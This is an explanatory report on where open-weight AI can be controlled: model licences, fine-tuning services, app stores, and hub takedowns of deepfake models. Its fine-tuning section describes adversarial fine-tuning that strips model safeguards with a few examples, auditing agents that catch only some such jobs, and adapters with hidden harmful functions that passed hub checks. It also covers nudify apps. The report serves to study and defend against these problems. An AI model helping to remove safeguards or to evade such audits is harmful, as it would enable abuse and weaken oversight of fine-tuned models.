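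To share revenue, the two companies have to agree on how much customers used the model. Reuters reported that access to data and auditing of token counts were among the unresolved issues in the August talks. Moonshot will presumably learn how much K3 each partner sells, which it could not find out about a host that only downloaded the weights. Misuse doesn't show up in total sales, so someone has to examine individual accounts or requests to detect it. But many customers choose an American host to keep their data away from a Chinese developer.

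A contract with a host can also bind the host's customers. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers from using the models or their outputs to build a competing product or AI model. Moonshot's public licence for K3 contains no such ban. A customer who wanted to build a competing model could download K3 and run it without a host, but would need the hardware.

Moonshot could pass safety rules down in the same way, for example by requiring each host to verify customers who ask for help with hacking tools. The public licence's only safety condition is that users obey the law, which they have to do anyway. The private agreements may contain more, but the terms reported so far concern money and data.

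The developer also has mixed incentives. If Moonshot cut off a careless partner, it would lose its share of that partner's revenue, and some customers would move to a rival model. It could still cut the partner off to protect its reputation or satisfy a government.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a separate licence for K3.1 Pro, "kimi-k3.1-pro", so K3's terms do not automatically apply to it. A developer can tighten its terms with each new model, but people who already have an older one can usually keep using it under the terms they received. Tunguz calls the trend "open until you scale" and expects more developers to let people experiment freely, then demand payment or a review from large hosts.

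### Do these contracts make a developer easier to regulate?

Before K3, an American host could download Moonshot's weights and sell access to the model without dealing with the company. That made it hard for the US government to intervene. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that courts might not allow a ban on this use of open weights, because a download might count as a transfer of information, which the relevant laws exempt.

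Interconnected argues that the new licence weakens this defence. A host that pays Moonshot 30% of its revenue is clearly doing business with a Chinese company. The US Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers them a security risk, though it has rarely used this power. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list that forbids Americans to deal with it. In either case, the contract would be much easier to prohibit than the download.

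The threat is serious for Moonshot. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he might add the company to a trade blacklist. US officials accuse it of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies the first accusation and attributes K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design.

Interconnected's argument is convincing for the large American hosts. Amazon would be unlikely to defy a ban, and it would be easy to check whether Bedrock still offered K3. According to Reuters, developers like Moonshot reach business customers mainly through the major clouds, so losing access to those clouds would hurt Moonshot. A government could use the threat of a ban to demand changes from Moonshot, such as safety tests before the next release.

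It would have much less power over the use of K3 itself. A ban on contracts would not reach hosts below the $20 million threshold, or companies that run the model internally and so have no contract. Hosts in other countries could continue as before, and American customers could use them over the internet unless a separate rule prevented it. If the ban removed only the large American hosts, it might push some customers towards companies that watch less carefully for misuse.

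Hosts and developers could adapt too. A host that lost K3 could offer GLM-5.3-Flash or another model under an MIT licence, which requires no agreement that the government could block. Moonshot could return to a nearly unrestricted licence like K2's for its next model if the risk of regulation came to outweigh the revenue from hosts. It would then have to give up its claim to part of the hosts' earnings, which it may find difficult as it prepares to go public in Hong Kong.

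## Does fine-tuning pass through a few services?

Someone who wants to modify a model as large as Kimi K3 usually needs a company that fine-tunes models for customers, which might charge $160 for a modest job. Fine-tuning a small model needs only an hour on one rented chip, at about $3, and normally nobody looks at the training data. No one appears to have measured how much fine-tuning happens each way.

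### What it costs to change a model

In fine-tuning, software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. A common setup for full fine-tuning uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for the latest adjustment, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady training. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 GPU.

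Training an adapter doesn't change the original weights, so each weight needs only the 2 bytes that store it. The same model then needs 16 gigabytes of memory, plus a little for the adapter and some working space, which fits easily on one H100.

Suppose a shop wants an 8-billion-weight model to answer customers in the shop's style. It has 5,000 past conversations of about 500 tokens each, and training goes through them twice, so it processes 5 million tokens. Adapter training takes roughly four calculations per weight for each token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ in total. An H100 doing 200 trillion calculations a second would finish in about 13 minutes. Renting one for a full hour, to allow for setup, costs $2.89 at the rate in Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*.

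The shop may not need a programmer either. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a tool that lets the AI model Claude do the fine-tuning. In its example, the user asks Claude in one sentence to train a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on a certain dataset. Claude checks the data, picks a chip, estimates the job at 20 minutes and $0.30, and submits it once the user agrees. For models with 3 to 7 billion weights, Hugging Face recommends an adapter and a budget of $15 to $40.

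A managed service provides the chips and the training software, and the customer supplies the data. One example is Tinker, from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines Lab, which trains adapters for open-weight models. At the rates in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, the shop's 5 million tokens would cost:

| Model | Weights | Where | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | One H100 from Runpod | $2.89 an hour | $2.89 |
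| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Tinker | $0.44 per million tokens | $2.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Tinker | $4.84 per million tokens | $24.20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Tinker | $32 per million tokens | $160 |

For the small model, the two routes cost about the same. For Kimi K2.6, Tinker is much cheaper than renting chips directly. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights alone would fill 25 H100s, so the shop would need four eight-chip servers. These would cost $153 an hour at Runpod's cluster rate of $4.79 per chip-hour, and someone would have to get the training software working across all four. Adapters let Thinking Machines use one pool of chips for many training runs, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*.

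Full fine-tuning of K2.6 would need about 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 H100s. Runpod's self-service clusters have at most 64 chips. With Nvidia B300s, the largest Runpod offers, a 64-chip cluster has 18.4 terabytes and costs $691 an hour, so the job might just fit. K3.1 Pro would need 45 terabytes, which would probably require a negotiated contract.

### What the services can see

Tinker's competitors include Together AI and Fireworks AI, which Cursor used for Composer 2. Large cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google also sell fine-tuning. Customers of these services normally upload their training data. Together AI, for instance, validates a dataset on its own servers before it quotes a price.

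The service also fine-tunes the model on machines it controls, so it can test the modified model before the customer gets it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker customers can send the model test prompts during training. Those prompts and the model's answers also pass through Thinking Machines' systems.

The services know less about who their customers are. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* require accurate account details and payment information and bar people on sanctions lists, but describe no procedure for verifying identity.

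Many customers avoid these services for ordinary privacy reasons. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, says that neither Together nor Tinker is approved for Stanford data and recommends local training for sensitive material. Privacy might lead both hospitals and criminals to prefer renting a bare machine.

For image models, the best-known service is probably the trainer on Civitai, a hub where people share adapters for particular characters or artistic styles. Users supply example images, and Civitai trains the adapter on chips it rents from Runpod. Runpod quotes a Civitai engineer saying the site trained 868,069 adapters on Runpod in one month. Civitai can examine the images and link them to an account. Runpod has little reason to know who the users are, because its customer is Civitai, but it could stop the whole trainer by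 ending the contract.

### Published rules and actual checks

Thinking Machines reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what Tinker's customers do, by machine or by hand. It can suspend an account that breaks its rules or poses a security risk. The rules forbid illegal use and anything the company considers harmful, which is broad enough to cover almost any misuse, but they do not specifically mention training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

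The company is more explicit about Inkling, its own family of open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (July 2026) forbids removing safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as help with biological weapons. It applies to modified versions and to people who run the model on their own machines, where the company has little chance of noticing a violation. The company could notice violations on Tinker, but most of the models there come from other developers, and this policy does not cover those models.

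Providers that check fine-tuning jobs usually start with the data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the normal practice, in which a classifier scans the training examples and the provider rejects a dataset if too many look harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also test the fine-tuned model.

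There seem to be no public figures on how many datasets any of these companies reject or how many accounts they close. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether a service checks every job or has never used its right to inspect them.

OpenAI is also leaving this business. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers for its closed models in May 2026, and its remaining self-service customers can create jobs only until 6 January 2027. Some of them will presumably turn to open-weight models, and so to services that often let customers take the finished weights away.

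### What a check on training data misses

A dataset of as few as ten examples can weaken a model's safeguards, even if each example is harmless on its own. The effect comes from the examples together, so a classifier that checks them one at a time won't detect it.

Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough check. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful versions of the company's models, all of which got past its existing defences, and five harmless versions for comparison. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run safety tests. It audited each version 20 times and gave it a risk score.

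With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is one mistaken audit out of 100, because the agent audited five harmless models 20 times each. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same setup caught only 6.2%. A simpler combination of tools caught 45.3% with no false alarms, which may be the more reliable result. The researchers chose attacks that are hard to detect, so a provider would probably do better against less subtle ones, and newer models may make better auditors.

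At a busy service, even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. If 10 of every 10,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would catch about six of them and flag about 100 harmless ones. Someone would have to review all 106, and the customers who submitted the harmless ones would have to wait.

The experiment suggests that a fine-tuning service is better placed than a hub to find these models. At the same false-alarm rate, the agent caught 23.1% of them when it could only read the data and 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test on the model. A hub usually receives the finished model without the data. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Civitai and LibLib, a Chinese site, check an adapter's preview images and description but have no tools to examine its weights. Adapters that the researchers had built with hidden harmful functions passed the checks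 on both sites.

Schulman, a co-author of the auditing study, works at Thinking Machines, so the company behind Tinker has the expertise to run such audits, but its terms do not commit it to running them. A missed case matters more there than it did at OpenAI, which kept customers' modified models on its own machines and could still monitor their use. Thinking Machines lets customers download modified versions of many open models, after which it can no longer monitor or withdraw them.

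### Who makes the modified models?

Hugging Face lets publishers record which model their own was derived from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants. Many families are similarly broad, with many models derived directly from one original, though a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

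A developer's choices about one popular base model can therefore affect many others, but its licence is a less dependable way to influence them. Among about 320,000 recorded links between a model and its descendant, the licence changed in 15% (roughly 48,000), mostly from stricter terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the original agreement, yet many descendants of Gemma carry the MIT or Apache licence, which contains none of Google's restrictions on use. Such changes often break the original terms, according to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Moonshot requires its licence to follow modified versions of K3, but publishers could drop it in the same way, at least small ones that have no contract with Moonshot.

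Descendant models are also less well documented than their parents. Their descriptions are on average about half as long, and about 30% contain automatically generated text. Someone who uses a model three generations down may have no easy way to learn how it was trained.

These modified models are widely used. Longpre and colleagues found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads went to models made by fine-tuning on examples and 16% to models made by continuing the original, broader training. Seven per cent went to models that had been modified at least twice. Models uploaded by individuals and online groups accounted for more than half of recent downloads, so hobbyists probably make many of the popular derivatives, although that figure includes groups that only repackage other people's models.

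The family trees cannot show how much fine-tuning went through managed services, because the records do not include where a model was trained. They also miss models whose publishers left the parent blank, and products like Composer 2 whose weights never reach a hub. In a single month, Civitai trained almost half as many adapters as Hugging Face had models of every kind, which suggests that one service can be very large in its own field. But nobody knows how many people train image adapters at home, so we can only guess Civitai's share.

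### Where a service is hard to avoid

Managed services do well on two of the tests for a chokepoint, because they can see the data and the finished model, and they can refuse the job. Their share of fine-tuning is unknown, and how easily people can avoid them depends almost entirely on the size of the model.

A fine-tuning service that refuses to remove a small model's safeguards does very little to stop people from removing them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes a few examples and a rented chip or a good gaming computer. Some people edit the weights directly, so there is no training data to check. Most people need to do neither, because they can download a version that someone else has already modified.

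A refusal is more of an obstacle with a model like K3.1 Pro, because few people could set up enough rented chips to fine-tune it themselves. A customer refused by Tinker could still try Together or Fireworks, so screening would work well only if all the services did it. There is little sign that they share information about customers they have turned away. If one person managed to fine-tune the model and published the adapter, everyone else could skip the training, though most of them would still need a host willing to load it.

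Services could probably do more about the accidental damage ordinary fine-tuning can do to safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies small fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. A service has the model from both before and after fine-tuning, so it could run the same safety test on each version and tell the customer what changed. The shop with 5,000 conversations would have no reason to go elsewhere to avoid that test.

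## Do app stores decide which AI apps reach the public?

Most people use AI through apps and never choose a host or fine-tune a model. On phones, Apple and Google decide which apps are easy to get. Both companies ban apps that undress people in photographs, but in January 2026 investigators found 64 of them in the two stores, with more than 700 million downloads in total. The stores have no control over websites that do the same thing, which receive tens of millions of visits a month.

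These "nudify" services turn a photo of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a realistic nude picture or video. They are a useful test of the stores' power because Apple and Google had already decided to keep them out.

### What the two companies control

Apple and Google review the apps that developers submit to the App Store and Google Play, and can reject an app or remove it later. They also take up to 30% of what users pay inside an app, according to *Broken Promises*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that scrutinises large technology companies. Each company ranks its store's search results, suggests search terms and sells advertisements among the results.

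The companies see much less of what an AI app does once people use it. The app on the phone may be little more than a text box connected to a model on the developer's server. Suppose a reviewer tests a new video app by uploading a portrait and typing "make her wave". The video is harmless, so the app passes. A customer can then upload a classmate's photo and type "make her undress".

Some developers also hide an app's purpose until it has passed review. Moon's *Apple updates App Store rules* (2026) reported that Apple tightened its policy on such imagery in October. AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026) describes the change as a crackdown on apps that use bait-and-switch tactics to get approved.

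App stores don't control websites opened in a phone's browser, or desktop software. A service can also run as a bot in a messaging app such as Telegram, where the user sends a photo to an automated account and gets an altered one back. Apple and Google could remove Telegram, but that would affect a huge number of people who use it for other things. Android users can also install apps from outside Google Play, and EU law requires Apple to allow rival stores on iPhones.

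### What investigators found in the stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of women. It found 64 apps that could show the women nude, partly nude, or in a bikini or similar clothing, and 38 of them were in both stores.

Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, used new accounts, searched each store for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each. Download and revenue figures in both investigations come from AppMagic, an analytics company.

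| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found in Google Play | 55 | 20 of the 49 in the search results |
| Apps found in Apple's App Store | 47 | 18 of the 46 in the search results |
| Downloads since launch | 705 million | 483 million |
| Revenue since launch | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Google then removed | 31 | 7 |
| Apps Apple then removed | 28 | 15 |

The April investigation looked only at the top search results, so its smaller numbers don't show that the stores had improved. Some apps appear in both columns, so adding the totals would count those apps twice.

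The 705 million downloads measure how widely the tools had spread, not how many people made fake nudes. Many of the apps have other uses. DreamFace, for example, makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos, and had more than 10 million downloads. Revenue across all the apps in the January investigation was about 17 cents per download, so most people probably tried an app once or used it for free.

Developers can build face-swapping apps that refuse to make fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. They could make fake nudes with 109 of them, another 16 refused only some attempts, and the remaining 30 apparently refused every time.

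Apple and Google removed apps quickly once outsiders gave them a list. Google took down 31 within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several. But the companies' systems kept leading people to similar apps. In April, an advertisement for a nudify app was the first result in three of the Apple searches. When the investigators began typing "AI NSFW", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more such apps.

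The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores' income from these apps may explain their lack of vigilance. But a 30% cut of the $117 million would give the stores at most $35 million combined over the apps' lifetime, a tiny amount compared with either company's revenue. Weak app review seems at least as likely an explanation.

The threat of removal changed some apps that stayed. By the April investigation, DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart no longer produced nudes in the tests, although all three would still put a woman in a bikini. The Polish developer of AI Dress Up, another app with more than 10 million downloads, released a stricter Android version on the day it answered the investigators. These developers had large audiences to lose. A developer whose app only undresses people has less reason to fix it and may do better by resubmitting it under another name.

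### The companies behind the websites

Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 nudify websites in 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Content delivery services make a site load faster and help it withstand attacks. Fifty-three of the sites let people sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments with the help of companies such as Coinbase and PayPal.

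Visitors were spread more widely across the sites. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted 20.7 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025, about a fifth of them to the busiest site. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reported that Cloudflare and Google also supply many of the sites where people post the finished images. A regulator might therefore prefer to deal with a few suppliers rather than dozens of sites.

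MrDeepFakes, a large site for fake pornographic videos, is the one clear case of a site closing after a supplier withdrew. It shut down in May 2025. Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the site's notice that a critical service provider had left for good and that the site had lost data it needed to continue. Losing the data may have mattered as much as losing the supplier, since a site with a good backup could have moved to another one.

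A nudify site would probably recover more easily than MrDeepFakes. Its visitors come for software that the owner can install on another company's servers, not for a library of videos that took years to build. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counts the closure of MrDeepFakes as progress against the spread of fake nudes, but finds that they were as easy to make as ever in late 2025.

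Meta kept running ads for nudifiers after promising in June 2025 to crack down on them. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Meta ran more than 25,000 that year, and that at least 4,431 had appeared since 4 December. Some led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes, so some of the advertisers may have been scammers.

Ten of the leading nudifier sites that Indicator tracked had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. A year later, the ten most-visited sites had more than 38 million visits (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The two lists may include different sites, so traffic may not have nearly quadrupled, but it clearly hadn't collapsed.

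The sites were still using Cloudflare and Google in December 2026, so nobody has really tested what would happen if both refused to serve them. A site can replace Google sign-in with an ordinary password, and it needs only one willing host. Card payments may be harder to replace, and payment companies have also put pressure on the model hub Civitai. But these sites are businesses, and Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* describes profit as the industry's driving motive. A site that loads slowly, can't advertise and can't take cards could lose enough casual customers to stop being worth running, even if it never goes offline.

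### What the EU banned

An AI Act amendment banning the tools themselves began to apply in the EU on 2 December 2026. Nobody may put on the EU market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the wording, along with a separate ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

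The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains who must comply. It guides how the law is interpreted but is not binding by itself.

- Providers, which put AI systems on the market, may not offer one that is intended to make such material. They also may not offer a general image tool that foreseeably and repeatedly makes it, unless the tool has adequate safeguards.
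- Deployers, mostly businesses and other organisations that use an AI system, break the ban only if they use it for this purpose. A company may still use a poorly protected image tool for ordinary pictures.

The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. They should match the state of the art and account for workarounds that need no "significant technical modification". When people bypass the safeguards, the provider must make reasonable corrections. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

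The developer of an open image model would therefore probably have to build in some protection, but would not have to answer for everyone who retrains the model to remove it. It is less clear whether the developer would have to answer for users who download an adapter that somebody else has trained, because training the adapter is a technical modification but the user does almost nothing. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper on fake nudes of members of the European Parliament, called for the new rules to cover misuse of open-weight models.

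The ban is narrower than the stores' own rules in that it does not cover partial nudity that leaves intimate parts hidden. An app that puts a stranger in a bikini can therefore be legal in the EU and still break Google's policy against apps that degrade people.

Apple and Google do not become providers of an app merely by listing it. The European Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta how they assess and limit the spread of nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check whom they serve.

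On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, which its Green party complained about (Grüne, 2026), and Ireland's AI office was five months old. This shows that authorities had prepared little, but it is too early to say whether the ban will work.

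Enforcers will also have trouble checking whether sites verify consent. Many sites ask users to tick a box to confirm that the person in the photo consented. To check whether a site does anything more, an investigator would have to upload a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis instead tested ten sites with an AI-generated portrait. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. But a site could argue that consent didn't apply because the woman wasn't real. Mantzarlis suggests giving investigators legal protection to test with real photos that people have donated, or giving regulators full access to how the sites process images.

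### Who can do without a store

App stores have the most power over developers who want a large audience of casual users. These developers can't easily reach iPhone users without meeting Apple's rules, much as bulk email senders have to meet Gmail's. A store could use this power to enforce other safety rules, such as requiring developers to show that they have tested their AI apps against common kinds of misuse.

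App store enforcement would have little effect on someone using a model to break into a company's network. That person is likely to work on a desktop computer, with a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on request) or a direct connection to a model host. Even people using nudify tools, which require no skill, can avoid the stores by using a browser.

An advantage of store rules is that they work whether or not a model is open. A reviewer can judge what an app produces without identifying the model behind it, which is often hard to do. Mantzarlis found at least two sites that sent photos to a model they labelled as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. An iPhone app called Uncensored AI used Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the April tests, Grok's own app refused to undress women, but Uncensored AI complied. Its developer said it then tightened the moderation settings,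 and the app kept using Grok.

The difference between the two apps supports Mozilla's broader claim in 2026 that control over AI is moving from models to the software built around them. Developers of this software can choose the model, add instructions to the user's request and decide which checks to run. Cursor, for example, chose Kimi for its coding tool.

Mozilla's developer survey also fits the claim. If developers don't build products on open models partly because infrastructure is missing, the companies that supply it will have considerable influence over which models people use. Open models' small share of revenue is weaker support, because it doesn't show that the makers of wrapper software have gained control.

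A developer's control over its app's users is also far from a chokepoint. Lakatos found 85 websites built on image models for much the same purpose. A popular coding tool is harder to match, but someone denied access can ask a coding agent to write a simpler one and connect it to a host, which would then be the only company left that could refuse them.

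## What happens when a platform removes a model?

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, and its users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Researchers later found that many deleted models were still available through an archive set up to preserve them. Hugging Face also hosts thousands of language models without safeguards, and has explained little about which ones it deletes. Removal probably makes a model harder to find, but nobody has measured how much abuse it prevents.

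### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Even a conscientious hub faces hard decisions about removing models, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains. A model file contains only numbers, and what the model produces depends on what each user asks for, so a moderator can't judge it by reading it, as they could a post on a social network.

A model can contain material that the hub can't easily find. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data and can repeat passages from it. A model can also combine facts from several web pages into an account of someone's life that appears on none of them. The hub often can't see the training data, and even if it could, it might not foresee the combinations.

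A model can also have many uses. Someone could use a model that writes racist abuse to harass people, or researchers could use it to build a better filter against abuse. A hub that looks only for models with a harmful purpose will also miss general-purpose models that people misuse.

Hugging Face had no content policy covering this problem when it faced it in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the politics section of 4chan, an anonymous message board. The section is notorious for racism and extremism. Kilcher let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times, then put it on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browser.

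Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demonstration and one-click installation. Researchers could still have used the model, but it would have been less convenient for everyone else. Hugging Face's staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the hub had no agreed way to decide which models were acceptable.

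### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). The site already banned sexual images of real people, but it allowed adapters that reproduced a real person's face and body. Users could download one and make whatever images they liked on their own computers.

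*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 models made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions that hinted at sexual use. Making an adapter that imitates someone took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home graphics card.

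The count relies largely on Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, which also helped users find the models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) gives a similar total. It estimates that about 15% of the 221,304 Civitai adapters it covered, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. Neither study could count the images people made with these models.

Civitai's bounties feature also let users pay each other to make things. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most asked for an adapter, which the buyer could reuse and share, and 323 asked for something depicting a real person. Only 24 of those 323 were openly sexual, but some of the others may also have had a sexual purpose.

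Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but such requests continued to appear. Its notice reminding users of the rules on real people's likenesses was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Civitai enforced its rules inconsistently even on a part of the site where it handled the payments.

Payment companies had more effect. Under pressure from them, Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. It still lost its mainstream payment processor and turned to cryptocurrency. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites this switch as an example of how sites adapt. In May, Civitai extended its ban on depicting real people from bounties to the whole site.

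404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes Civitai's ban to the payment processors. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) also mentions new regulations, and the US Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing nonconsensual intimate images. The processors had influence because Civitai needed them to accept card payments, though users didn't need them just to copy a file from the site.

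### Where the deleted models went

Users organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. This broke Hugging Face's rules, which by then prohibited "sexual content created without explicit consent". Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there more than a week after 404 Media covered them. Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In July 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers were still finding models on the site that could make sexual deepfakes.

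The 5,000 re-uploaded models equal about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Copies also went elsewhere, so the other six-sevenths did not necessarily disappear.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) traced copies of models across eight image-model hubs. They searched for 99 words associated with harmful uses, had GPT-5 classify the results by their descriptions, and found 23,947 harmful models published between October 2022 and May 2026. When they checked a sample by hand, the classifier was right 90% of the time.

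"Harmful" here covers anything that the published rules of at least one hub prohibited or restricted, including ordinary pornography and copies of cartoon characters. Only 935 of the models, or 3.9%, imitated real people. The researchers counted each version and each copy of a model separately.

More of these models appeared in April 2025 than in any other month, mostly on an archive that lists models from other hubs. Nearly four-fifths of the archive's new entries that month were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The published percentages imply that the archive added at least 570 harmful models from Civitai that day.

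Wang and colleagues describe this as a rapid migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. But every harmful model they found on the archive was a copy from another hub, and Civitai received almost as many new harmful models in May (446) as in April (451). It seems more likely that somebody copied the models in bulk, expecting Civitai to delete them, than that hundreds of developers moved on the same day. A bulk import the archive had already planned could also have caused the spike.

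The archive's copies preserved models that Civitai later removed. Of the 8,318 harmful models on the archive, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but could still be downloaded.

### What people shared on 4chan

A list of archived models doesn't show whether anyone uses them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*) came closer to showing use by studying a section of 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone they name or whose photo they post. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos as AI fakes of real people.

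The posts also contained working links to 4,216 models, 1,451 of which were described as being for sexual content. An archive of models removed from other sites accounted for 98.7% of those 1,451. Almost all the models shared through the archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had been deleted from their original platform at least once.

| | Wang and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
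|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Eight hubs for image models | One section of 4chan |
| Period | October 2022 to May 2026 | 27 January to 8 March 2026 |
| Models found | 23,947 harmful models | 1,451 sexual models |
| Share that imitate a particular person | 3.9% | 59.6% |
| Archived models deleted at their source | 12% | 63% |

The results in the last row probably differ because the two studies covered different kinds of models. Most of the models shared on 4chan imitated a particular person, which Civitai had banned. Most of those in the other study were pornographic or copied fictional characters, and Civitai still allowed many of them. The 4chan study also included models that had been deleted and later restored.

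The 98.7% figure covers only links that still worked, which favours an archive built to keep models available. If users also posted many Civitai links that later stopped working, the archive's share of all posted links would be lower. Cui and colleagues counted links rather than downloads, and they could not observe private groups on services such as Discord and Telegram.

Even so, people who had lost access to models on two large hubs came to depend heavily on one archive. The files behind such an archive can also come from a small number of accounts. The archive that Wang and colleagues studied mostly links to files on other sites, and for about a quarter of its harmful models it links to copies on Hugging Face. Only 424 accounts had uploaded those copies, which consisted of 3,820 files in 942 repositories (folders with their own web page).

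Hugging Face therefore also has a chance to remove many of the models that Civitai deleted. It relies heavily on users to report bad content, but about 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one, so a visitor might not realise what they contained. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs share the hashes of models they ban. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. If Civitai shared the hash of each banned adapter, Hugging Face could automatically find every exact copy, whatever its name.

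Matching files by hash would take little effort and would probably catch most of the existing copies, since people who archive files usually want them unchanged. It would also be easy to evade, because changing a single number in a file changes its hash. Archivists have also prepared for losses. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, so deleting one would have left every file available in the other.

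### Did abuse fall?

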